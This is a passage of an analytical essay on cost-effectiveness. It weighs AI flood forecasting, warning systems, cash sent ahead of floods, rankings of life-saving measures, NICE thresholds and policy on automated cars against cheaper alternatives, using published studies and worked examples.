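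GiveWell also recommends New Incentives, a charity that pays parents small sums to have their babies vaccinated. In a review of its own work, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell estimated that the eventual end of these payments lowers the programme's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30% in new areas. A 30% reduction would raise a cost of $5,000 per death averted to about $7,100, still a third of the cost for the X-ray camps.

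For Penda, the closest alternative to AI is better training and supervision. In 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda added simple automatic reminders to its records system and worked with staff on the quality of care. Korom and colleagues report that the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. This is a before-and-after comparison of a surrogate outcome, so it doesn't show that patients did better. But it may help explain why AI Consult had so little left to improve. A clinic without such a programme might gain more from AI than Penda did, or might do better to start with reminders and supervision.

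TB programmes can also save more lives by screening people at higher risk. GiveWell judges in *Mass Screen-and-Treatment Programs for Tuberculosis* that screening whole populations is probably less cost-effective than the programmes it funds, because most of the people screened are at low risk. It has instead recommended $15.1 million over five years for a programme in India to prevent TB in young children who live with a TB patient (GiveWell, 2024). About 1.5% of the people screened in the Nigerian camps had TB that the AI detected. If the teams had visited places where the share was 5%, the cost per death averted would have been about $11,000 instead of $22,000, a far bigger saving than free software would bring.

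## Flood and storm warnings

In the Nigerian TB camps, the AI licence was a small part of the cost, and most of the money went on reaching and testing people. Flood warnings are similar. Once a model exists, forecasting one more river costs very little. But a forecast saves someone only if an official or an app turns it into a warning, the warning arrives in time, and the person believes it and has somewhere safe to go.

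Delays in passing on a warning can use up much of the lead time that a forecast provides. Hallegatte's *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries* reports that after the Elbe and Danube floods of 2002, 65% of the people who had taken no precautions said the warning came too late. In Saxony, the authorities sent out a warning 20 hours before the flood, but 45% of businesses did not hear from them directly. Some forecasts save lives without reaching the public. Before floods in southern France in 2002, emergency services moved 22 rescue helicopters into the area, and they believe this saved about 100 people.

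### What Google's system predicts

Google's river model estimates how much water will flow past a point on each of the next seven days. Google trained it on records from 5,680 river gauges, but it forecasts from weather data and maps, so it also works on rivers without gauges. Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries have the fewest.

*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) compares Google's AI model with GloFAS, the global flood system run for the European Commission. It scores both from 0 to 1, combining the share of floods predicted with the share of predictions that were right. Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day. The test favoured GloFAS, because the AI had to forecast floods for rivers and years that were not in its training data.

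Five extra days is a large gain, but both systems still make many mistakes. For floods of a size expected once in five years, the AI's same-day score averaged 0.46 in its best region, the South West Pacific, and 0.21 in its worst, South America. GloFAS's scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.15. If false alarms are as common as missed floods, a score of 0.46 means that the system misses just over half of all floods. The test counted a prediction as correct if it was up to two days early or late. For larger floods, expected once in ten years, the AI beat GloFAS at 49% of gauges and at least matched it at 76%.

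GloFAS is a fair baseline for judging AI flood forecasts in countries with no forecasts of their own. The gain from AI is likely to be smaller in countries where engineers already watch the main rivers.

### From two billion people to those who act

*Google & EW4A* (Nearing, September 2025) put the number of people covered at 700 million, in more than 150 countries. Google's 2026 figure is over two billion, in about the same number of countries. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) says the 2026 figure covers "the most significant" river floods, so part of the increase may come from a different way of counting.

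Far fewer people receive an alert. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* cites a 2019 survey of flood-hit villages in Bihar, a poor state in northern India, in which only about one person in five used a smartphone. In early research by Yale and Google, reported by Fortune (2020), about 65% of people who got a warning took some protective step, and an alert doubled the chance of acting.

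These figures suggest that, of every 1,000 villagers covered by a forecast, roughly 200 would get the alert on their own phone and 130 would act on it. About 65 of those would have acted anyway, so the alert changes what about 65 people do. The number may be higher now, because more people own smartphones and owners tell their neighbours. But not every protective step saves a life, since it can be as small as moving grain to a higher shelf.

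### The claim of 23,000 lives a year

Nearing and colleagues, citing the World Bank, write that better flood warnings in developing countries would save an average of 23,000 lives a year. The number comes from Hallegatte's paper, which covers all weather disasters, including storms and heatwaves. Floods killed about 45,000 people from 2011 to 2020, or about 4,500 a year, so flood warnings could not save 23,000 a year.

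Hallegatte also assumed, rather than measured, that good warning and evacuation systems would cut the yearly risk of dying in a weather disaster from 7.5 to 4 per million people. Among 5.7 billion people, that would avert about 20,000 deaths a year. The 23,000 figure matches the number who would still die at the lower rate, so it may be an error, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the assumption. Hallegatte put the cost at about $1 billion a year, or $50,000 per death averted, and expected much larger economic benefits from better weather services for farms, airlines and power companies.

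River forecasts can affect only a small part of this total. Zlydenko and Cohen cite an estimate that flash floods, which follow heavy rain within hours, cause about 85% of flood deaths, or more than 5,000 a year. That leaves roughly 900 for all other floods. Nearing and colleagues cite a claim that warnings cut flood deaths by up to 43%. Even if river warnings achieved that everywhere, they would avert about 390 deaths a year. Official counts miss some deaths, including many from disease after the water recedes, so warnings could avert several times as many, but that would still be far below 23,000.

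Google began forecasting urban flash floods in March 2026, up to 24 hours ahead. It trained the model on floods that another AI had found in news reports. Zlydenko and Cohen estimate that official US flash flood warnings catch 22% of major floods and are right at least 44% of the time. They say their model, judged in the same way, does about as well in many poorer countries. If it catches 22% of floods everywhere, those floods account for about 1,100 of the 5,000 deaths. If half of the people in danger got the alert and half of those escaped because of it, the system would avert about 275 deaths a year. Escaping may be hard, because each forecast covers a square 20 kilometres across and does not show which streets will flood.

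### Volunteers in Bihar

*Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2025) describes the main field test of Google's river forecasts, a randomised trial in 319 panchayats (local councils that each cover a few villages) in Bihar. In 160 panchayats, trained volunteers with smartphones pass on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, telephone and door-to-door visits. The other 159 have no volunteers, but people there with Android phones still get the alerts. The trial therefore measures what volunteers add to the forecasts, but it can't show what the forecasts themselves achieve, because both groups have them.

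IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results.

| Effect of having volunteers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to get any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to get one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

Without volunteers, households received less than one alert each per season. Away from the riverbank, households with volunteers were also 42.8% more likely to protect themselves before a flood, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*.

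Households in the volunteer areas spent 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on injuries, about $100 in all. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves $12 to $36 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding, a high return for warnings given by loudspeaker and telephone. The estimate relies on what families remembered spending, and the final results may show smaller savings.

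None of the published results include deaths. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, Jagnani and Pande ask whether the system saves more lives, and no other field study of Google's flood forecasts seems to have measured this. The Bihar trial is probably too small to measure it. Floods killed about 16,000 people between 2000 and 2010 in a river basin of 600 million people, or about 2.5 per million a year. At that rate, about nine of the 3.6 million people in the trial area would die in floods each year. The survey covers only about 6,000 households, so it would probably record no deaths.

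The same arithmetic suggests that volunteers are an expensive way to prevent drowning in a place like Bihar. The reported savings imply a cost of very roughly $5 per household. If the risk in these villages were five times the basin's average and volunteers prevented a third of the deaths, covering the whole area would cost about $3.6 million a year and prevent 15 deaths, or $240,000 per death prevented. The better argument for the programme is that it protects people's health and belongings.

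### What accurate temperature forecasts are worth

The best evidence that more accurate forecasts prevent deaths concerns ordinary temperature forecasts in the United States. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) estimates that making these forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year.

Shrader and colleagues measured the value of forecasts by comparing deaths on days with the same actual temperature but different forecasts. Comparing hot days with mild ones would not isolate that value, because heat kills people whether or not anyone forecasts it. The researchers used every recorded US death from 2005 to 2017 and the official day-ahead forecast for each county, and adjusted for season, county and date. The remaining differences between forecasts are close to random, because forecasters already use everything they know and nobody can predict which way they will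 be wrong.

On days forecast to average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool led to 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about 3% of a normal day's deaths. Forecasts that were too hot made no clear difference. In freezing weather, forecasts that were too warm were the dangerous ones. Smaller errors in both directions mean fewer deaths, because the deaths caused by errors in one direction are not offset by lives saved by errors in the other.

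People respond to these forecasts. On very hot days, a forecast one degree higher cut leisure time by 40 minutes and slightly raised home electricity use at the same actual temperature. Official heat warnings do not explain the result, which hardly changed when the researchers accounted for them. It also changed little when they accounted for humidity, wind and air pollution, which could both cause forecast errors and kill people.

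The 2,200 deaths averted would be less than 0.1% of American deaths, and a 2022 draft of the study put the figure at 1,700. Some of those saved may have lived only a few weeks longer. Halving the errors would also be hard, because they shrank by only about a fifth over the 12 years of the study. An AI model that cut them by 10% might avert roughly 500 deaths a year. Better forecasts could still be excellent value. Even if halving the errors required doubling the US weather service's budget of about $1 billion, each death averted would cost about $450,000, a small fraction of the $13 million at which US transport officials value a statistical life.

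Almost every American can see tomorrow's temperature on a phone or television and respond by staying indoors, so the result may not apply to a village where few people receive forecasts.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Two years later the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which combines forecasts with volunteers and public shelters. When Cyclone Sidr approached in 2007, volunteers spread the warning with megaphones, loudspeakers on bicycles and house visits. Hallegatte calls it a "simple low-technology system".

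| | Gorky, 1991 | Sidr, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 140,000 | About 3,400 |
| Households aware of the warning | 60% | More than 85% |

The programme was already 19 years old when Cyclone Gorky struck, so volunteers alone were not enough. By 2007 there were twice as many volunteers, and forecasts had improved. About 3.2 million of the 8 million people on the coast left their homes, although only about 60% of the shelters were usable.

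Evacuation can't explain the whole difference in deaths. If the 40% who left in 2007 had faced the same risk as everyone else, moving them to complete safety would have cut deaths by 40%, from 140,000 to 84,000. Volunteers may have moved the people in most danger first, which would have saved more lives. Sidr also came ashore partly over the Sundarbans, a large mangrove forest where few people live. Embankments, sturdier houses and better roads probably helped too.

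The programme could still be very good value. If it accounts for only a tenth of the difference in deaths between the two storms, and such a storm comes every 16 years, it averts about 850 deaths a year. Hallegatte allows $50 million per country over five years for forecasts, warnings and evacuation orders. At that price, each death averted would cost about $12,000, excluding shelter construction.

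Worldwide trends are harder to interpret. Weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year at the start of the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, according to Prothom Alo's *Early warning systems send disaster deaths plunging*. The UN credits early warnings with the fall. Yet Hallegatte found no visible trend in developing countries between 1970 and 2011, because a few catastrophes dominate the figures. A comparison that starts with the 1970 cyclone will show a steep fall almost regardless of what happened later. The fall is more impressive because populations grew, but better housing, health care and famine relief should share the credit with warnings.

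### Messages to every phone

*Cell broadcast* sends a message from a mobile phone mast to every compatible phone in range, without requiring an app or a list of numbers. The United Nations' *Fast Facts* (2025) reports that 80% of people own a mobile phone and 95% live within reach of mobile broadband. If alerts reached 80% of Bihar's villagers instead of 20%, and people responded as they did in the early research, the number who acted because of the alert would rise from 65 to 260 in every 1,000.

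That is an optimistic guess. Phone ownership is lower among the poor, and about 30% of people in Bihar could not read in 2018. Cell broadcast does not seem to have had a randomised trial like the one in Bihar. Its cost per death averted depends mostly on how dangerous the country is, since the equipment costs much the same whether or not a flood comes. If it cost $5 million a year, each death averted would cost $50,000 in a country where it saved 100 people a year and $1 million where it saved five.

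Someone also has to decide to send the message. Floods in Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, and many asked why residents and visitors had not been better warned. The United States already had the technology to alert them. Aoun Angueira (2026), in *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions, expands*, describes an alert process that can get stuck in bureaucracy and often depends on difficult human decisions.

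### Cash before the flood

A family that gets a warning may be unable to afford a boat or shelter for its animals, so some aid agencies use forecasts to decide when to send money. In 2020 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent $53 each to about 23,000 households in Bangladesh before and during a severe flood, a total of $1.2 million. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that these households lost fewer assets and did less costly borrowing than similar households that were not paid. Adults in the paid households were still eating somewhat better three months later. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

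An agency that would have helped anyway should compare giving cash early with giving the same cash later. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal (Christian, Dunsch and Heirman, 2025), families who got money within days of a flood had better food security and mental well-being overall than families who got it months later. In Nepal, WFP paid $117 each to about 12,500 households, or $1.5 million in total. The extra cost of paying early is much lower than that, because the agency would have spent most of the money anyway. The published results cover food, debt and well-being, and do not show whether early cash prevents deaths.

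AI forecasts have begun to trigger such payments. Diaz and Royz report that in Nigeria in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send cash at least five to seven days before the flood peak. According to Rest of World, the charity plans to run a randomised trial in Bangladesh in 2026 with four groups. Families would get $85 before a flood, $85 afterwards, only a warning, or nothing. Comparing the last two groups would show what a warning achieves without money, which the trial in Bihar can't do.

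### Better forecasts or better delivery?

In this invented example, floods without warnings would kill 1,000 people a year on a coast and another 1,000 in a river valley. In both regions, 60% of people who receive a warning move to safety, which cuts their risk of death by 90%. The coast has many volunteers but poor forecasts, while the river valley has good forecasts that few people hear about.

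| | Coast | River valley |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in floods that somebody forecasts | 30% | 70% |
| People whom the warning reaches | 70% | 30% |
| Deaths averted now | 113 | 113 |
| Deaths averted if forecasts catch 20 points more | 189 | 146 |
| Deaths averted if warnings reach 20 points more | 146 | 189 |

Warnings now avert 113 deaths in each region. Better forecasts would save 76 more people on the coast but only 32 more in the valley, while better delivery would save more people in the valley than on the coast. The valley should still use a better forecast if it is free, as Google's are. With both improvements, warnings there would avert 243 deaths.

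Earlier forecasts can change which improvement saves more lives, because they give people more time to leave. If a better model in the valley also raised the evacuation rate from 60% to 80%, it would avert 194 deaths, slightly more than better delivery. But where people have no shelter or boat, neither improvement will save many of them.

A local system can sometimes both forecast a flood and deliver the warning. Dialogue Earth describes a sensor under a bridge in Nepal that alerts a volunteer's phone when the river rises. The volunteer then contacts people about 20 kilometres downstream, including some across the border in Bihar. If the water moves at two metres a second, they have nearly three hours before it arrives. Google's model can give days of notice, but a sensor that measures water already in the river is less likely to raise a false alarm.

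### False alarms and missing gauges

New Orleans evacuated unnecessarily for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004, which made it harder to persuade people to leave before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Hallegatte. Villagers can learn to ignore alarms just as hospital nurses do. Suppose a region lowers its warning threshold and so catches 90% of floods instead of 70%. If 60% of people used to leave when warned, and false alarms cut that share to below 47%, more people will die than before.

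AI forecasts also depend on instruments and staff that a government might expect AI to replace. Google's river model doesn't use live river levels, so it would keep producing forecasts if a country closed its gauges. But nobody could check those forecasts against measured river levels, and later versions of the model would have less data to learn from. GiveDirectly's project in Bangladesh compares Google's forecasts with local gauges for this reason. The model's weather data also come partly from rain gauges. Nearing and colleagues say that more river data is the best way to improve forecasts, and the World Meteorological Organization lists filling gaps in observation networks among its priorities, alongside AI pilot projects (WMO, 2025).

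Cutting local staff could do harm sooner. Suppose the river valley in the example adopts the better forecasts but dismisses some of the people who deliver warnings, and warnings then reach 20% of residents instead of 30%. The warnings would avert 97 deaths a year, 16 fewer than with the old forecasts.

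## When a cheaper alternative is a fair comparison

Comparing AI X-rays with bed nets, or robotaxis with speed limits, is useful only if somebody could choose between them. The argument for such comparisons rests on opportunity cost. When the budget is fixed, moving money from an expensive way of preventing deaths to a cheaper one saves more lives than it loses. Moving more money keeps helping until the cheaper measure has nobody left to help, or until preventing one more death costs the same with either measure.

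### 60,000 more lives for the same money

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues, collected the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. Some saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

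In 1996 Tengs and Graham took the 185 measures with national figures and asked experts how widely each was used. They estimated that the country spent $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years of life, with about 60,200 more lives saved each year. The country could also have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. That is more than it spent, presumably because some measures save more money than they cost.

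Tengs's 1997 report for the NCPA, a US think tank, gives examples.

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Sickle-cell screening of Black newborns | $236 |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million |
| Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants | $5.4 million |

Moving $45,000 a year from phosphorus plants to sickle-cell screening would gain 192 years of life and lose about three days. But screening could use only that much more, because 80% of Black newborns were already screened. The remaining $2.75 million spent on the plants would have to go to something less cost-effective.

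### Problems with the rankings

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185 had never taken effect. Nobody had even proposed the $99 billion chloroform rule. No money was being spent on measures that weren't in effect, so there was none to move to alternatives. Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as entirely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 of the 79 as partly in force.

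Government regulations accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion, so imaginary rules can't explain more than about a fifth of the total. These rules could explain a larger share of the money that Tengs and Graham moved, since they were often the most expensive measures. Some rules also appeared several times. For example, controlling arsenic at glass plants had estimates of $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, and switching from one to the other wouldn't actually save money.

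Heinzerling also criticizes the studies for leaving out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, and for *discounting* future years of life by 5% a year, so that a year gained 42 years from now counted as an eighth of a year. Tengs replied that without discounting it would always seem better to bank the money and save more lives later. Heinzerling answered that pollution has to be stopped now to prevent later deaths. Discounting matters a great deal for cancers that take decades to develop, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Even if discounting had cut the benefit of the phosphorus controls to a quarter, they would still cost about $1.3 million per year of life without it.

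Graham called the wasted opportunities "statistical murder" and blamed the regulatory system for them. Yet over half of the potential gain was in medicine, where one measure was having doctors advise smokers to quit. Rearranging the Environmental Protection Agency's own spending would have produced less than 2% of the gain. The study is reasonable evidence that the US could have saved many more lives for the same money, but the figure of 60,200 is far too precise, and most of it does not represent deaths caused by bad regulation.

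### What people would pay and what patients give up

A ranking shows which measure to fund first but not where to stop. One way to set a limit is to use the value of a statistical life, which US transport officials put at roughly $13 million. Tengs assumed that preventing a death gains 10 to 20 years of life after discounting, which would make each year worth $650,000 to $1.3 million. Older studies often used lost earnings instead, including 15 of the 24 benefit-cost analyses that Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed. That method gives little value to the life of a retired person.

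A health service with a fixed budget needs a different limit, based on what its other patients lose when it buys something new. In England, Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated this by comparing health spending with deaths across local areas. They adjusted for need because areas with sicker people tend to get more money, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Their 2015 estimate was about £13,000 per QALY, and later estimates by the same group were as low as £6,000. The health department uses £15,000.

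NICE's thresholds are higher than any of these. NICE (2025) announced that the range for new medicines would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, and the change has since taken effect. The government decided on the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States. The new range applies to technology appraisals, which will cover a small number of digital tools under a scheme described in Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026). NICE wanted to extend the new range to its other guidance on health technology but was waiting for the government to decide.

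Suppose an AI system costs the health service £30 million and gains 1,000 QALYs. It would meet a cost-effectiveness threshold of £30,000 per QALY. But if the services that lose the £30 million would have produced a QALY for every £15,000, other patients lose 2,000 QALYs, a net loss of 1,000.

Cross, Claxton and Hill applied this reasoning in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (2026). They expect the deal to add £44.7 billion to England's spending on new medicines by 2036 and to cause 229,000 excess deaths by diverting money from other care. They also say the health service averts one death for every £153,000 it spends. At that rate, £44.7 billion would correspond to about 292,000 deaths, close to their separate total of 291,000, which includes the effects on social care.

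A critical reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), applied the same method to pay rises for resident doctors and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. Pay rises do have an opportunity cost, so the comparison is a weak way to discredit such headlines. A stronger objection is that Cross and colleagues count no benefit from the medicines. If all the extra money bought new medicines at £30,000 per QALY, the gain would offset half of the loss calculated at the health department's £15,000 per QALY. The offset would be smaller if much of the money went on higher prices for the same drugs, and larger in the long run because drug prices often fall by over 90% when patents and other protections expire.

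The drug industry's trade body makes the opposite mistake in a claim reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026). The 15,000 figure counts patients who might gain but doesn't subtract those who lose other care.

The £15,000 figure reflects the average service that would be cut if the budget were squeezed. Some services are better value, such as helping people to stop smoking, which Cross and colleagues estimate costs no more than £6,875 per QALY. A manager choosing between an AI system and a stop-smoking clinic should compare the AI with the clinic. If the money would come from a general cut, £15,000 is the fairer figure.

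### Would the money have gone anywhere else?

If a city turned a robotaxi company away, its investors would put their money into another business they expected to profit from, not into speed cameras or mosquito nets. The company's spending per death averted is therefore a poor measure of what the city gives up by letting it operate. Tengs and Graham did not separate private spending from public spending, and Heinzerling asks why they then left out spending on soft drinks and leaf blowers.

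This objection to comparing with cheaper alternatives holds when investors and passengers pay the full cost. The company's accounts and its agreements with the city should show whether they do. The objection does not hold for a hospital that buys an alert from its own budget, or for a donor who could give to malaria charities instead. Even a privately funded service can use public resources that could be put to other uses.

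| Public resource | What else it could do | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies and tax breaks | Pay for cameras, roundabouts or nurses | The amount, and whether the company would have come without it |
| Staff time | Inspect other vehicles, answer other emergencies | Hours that regulators, police and fire crews spend on the service |
| Road space | Bus lanes, wider pavements | Empty miles, time spent at the kerb and delays to buses |
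| Political attention | Pass a law on speed limits | Bills and hearings that the city postponed |

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year of its own money on robotaxis that avert two deaths, while the city spends $1 million on permits and training for fire crews. The city pays $500,000 per death averted, less than the roughly $1 million it might pay with a well-placed speed camera. If the city adds a $5 million subsidy, its cost rises to $3 million per death averted, and the same $6 million spent on cameras would avert six deaths instead of two. The subsidy averts no additional deaths if the company would have come without it.

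### When politics rules out the cheaper measure

Speed cameras are not a fair comparison for a city whose state bans them, at least until the law changes. Recent votes, court rulings and the experience of similar places that tried to introduce a measure can show whether it is really blocked.

Political obstacles can disappear quickly, so an auditor should give a blocked measure a probability of passing instead of leaving it out. American seat-belt laws might have seemed hopeless in 1983, but within four years states had passed enough of them to triple belt use. If lower speed limits in Washington DC would avert 2.5 deaths a year and have a 40% chance of passing, their expected benefit is one death averted a year. Robotaxis that replaced 7% of the city's driving and cut deaths per mile by 85% would avert about 1.5 deaths a year. Their expected benefit would be larger only if their chance of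 approval were above two in three, and a council member has already refused to advance the bill that would allow them.

Whether the objection holds also depends on who makes it. An adviser may have to take the council's views as given, but a council with the power to lower the speed limit can't cite its own reluctance as a reason to ignore that option. The objection also fails if the AI system is part of the obstacle, for example if officials postpone safer streets because they expect robotaxis to solve the problem. Council emails and minutes might show whether this has happened. The time legislators spend on a robotaxi bill counts against the bill only if they would otherwise have spent it passing something useful.

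### Measures that work together

Often a buyer can fund both the AI system and the cheaper alternative. In an invented example, 100 patients a year die of sepsis in a hospital. Standard treatment orders would avert 12 of these deaths for $100,000, and an AI alert on its own would avert 8 for $400,000. The value of adding the alert to the orders depends on how the two interact.

| How they interact | Deaths averted by both | Added by the alert | Cost per death added |
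|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly help the same patients | 14 | 2 | $200,000 |
| They work independently | 19 | 7 | $57,000 |
| Each makes the other more effective | 26 | 14 | $29,000 |

On its own, the alert costs $50,000 per death averted. A hospital that could avert deaths elsewhere for $100,000 each should buy both measures in the second and third cases, but only the standard orders in the first.

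The best evidence would come from a trial with four groups, in which patients get neither measure, only the first, only the second, or both. The tuberculosis trial in Malawi had no group with AI X-rays alone, so it could estimate what AI added to HIV testing but not whether each service made the other more effective.

A hospital with enough money for both measures may still be unable to carry out both if they need the same nurses. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* (2026) describes demand for care growing faster than the workforce can. Under those conditions, a hospital can't simply hire more nurses, so an auditor should count the nursing hours each measure takes from other patients.

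### Technologies that may become cheaper

Manufacturers often learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. A common way to model this is to assume that costs fall by a fixed share each time total production doubles:

Cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*n*

Suppose a robotaxi costs $150,000 and the share *r* is 15%. To halve the price, the company's total production would have to double a little over four times, to about 19 times the number of cars it has built so far. If it has built 5,000, a city that pays for 100 more lowers the price of the next car by about 0.5%, or $700. Almost all of the benefit goes to later buyers in other places.

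This is a reason for a national government, or several together, to support a promising technology, but a weak reason for one hospital or city to pay far more than its usual limit. Each buyer is too small to make much difference, and if all of them wait, nobody pays for the learning. The reply to Cross and colleagues makes the same argument about drug prices and research.

Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to use, so a record of falling prices is not enough to prove that use lowers them. Drugs, for example, become cheaper mainly when rivals can copy them. A buyer who expects that kind of fall should consider waiting for it. The evidence should also show which costs will fall. In the English telehealth trial, most of the money went on staff and support, not equipment. Subsidizing only the software would do little to reduce the cost of such a service, and would still use public money that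 could save lives now.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of delay

Waiting for a technology to improve also leads to preventable deaths if it already works. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for automated cars. One allowed sales when the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions they tried.

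*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, sales start in 2040 with cars that are already nearly perfect. Adoption takes 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

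Most of the difference comes from the 20-year head start. The next table shows a test of this using a much simpler model, in which there are 40,000 road deaths a year without automation and both safety and use grow steadily. RAND's totals are higher partly because it assumed that travel and deaths would otherwise grow.

| Policy | Years until cars do 80% of driving | Lives saved by 2070, simple model |
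|---|---|---|
| Sell in 2020 at 10% safer | 40 | 840,000 |
| Wait until 2040 for 90% safer | 30 | 430,000 |
| Wait until 2025 for 90% safer | 30 | 860,000 |
| Wait until 2025 for 90% safer | 40 | 720,000 |

Waiting would do about as well as selling early if the cars could become nearly perfect in five years without wide use and buyers then adopted them faster. Kalra and Groves found the same exception but thought such rapid improvement without wide deployment implausible. Waymo has since come close to that improvement for injury crashes while doing only a tiny share of US driving, though this has not been shown for deaths. Its cars improved partly by carrying passengers on public roads, but its record suggests that a company can make its cars much safer with a limited service in a few cities, which is a policy between selling early and waiting.

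The 500 scenarios show that the result holds under many assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt automated cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users have to supply those figures, along with traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars and whether older automated cars can be upgraded.

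Kalra, whose husband had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, also warned that a crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry. If early sales in the simple model had a 30% chance of causing a backlash that delayed everything until 2040, they would save about 720,000 lives on average, the same as waiting until 2025 in the table's last row.

### The value of waiting for evidence

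RAND's model treats the cars' safety as known, but buyers of a new system often don't know whether it works. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) notes that proving automated cars safe on the road before they go on sale could take decades. A trial of a system used in hospitals can sometimes show within a year or two whether it works.

Suppose a health service is considering an AI alert that costs £10 million a year for ten years. The alert either averts 200 deaths a year or does nothing. At £153,000 per death averted, spending the same money on other care would avert about 65 deaths a year, so buying the alert saves 135 more lives a year if it works and loses 65 if it doesn't. A trial that shows clearly whether the alert works takes a year and costs £2 million, which would avert about 13 deaths if spent on other care.

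| Decision | Net lives saved over ten years if the alert has a 50% chance of working | If it has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Buy it for every hospital now and keep it | 350 | 1,150 |
| Hold a small trial first, then decide | 590 | 1,080 |
| Start in half of the hospitals, chosen at random, then decide | 610 | 1,140 |

If the alert has a 50% chance of working, waiting a year for evidence saves 240 more lives than buying it at once, because waiting avoids the risk of spending nine more years' money on an alert that doesn't work. If the chance is 90%, the year's delay loses more lives than the evidence saves. Even at 50%, waiting five years for a trial would save fewer lives than buying at once.

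Introducing the alert in half of the hospitals first is nearly as good as the best choice in one case and better than the other choices in the second, because some patients benefit while researchers collect evidence. This approach works only if the health service is willing to stop using a system that fails. Buying the alert for every hospital at once would leave no comparison group, which could make it hard to find out whether the alert had worked.

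Delay has this kind of value only if someone uses the time to learn. Washington published nothing from its robotaxi safety study for more than three years after the deadline, and that wait may have led to between one and four deaths.
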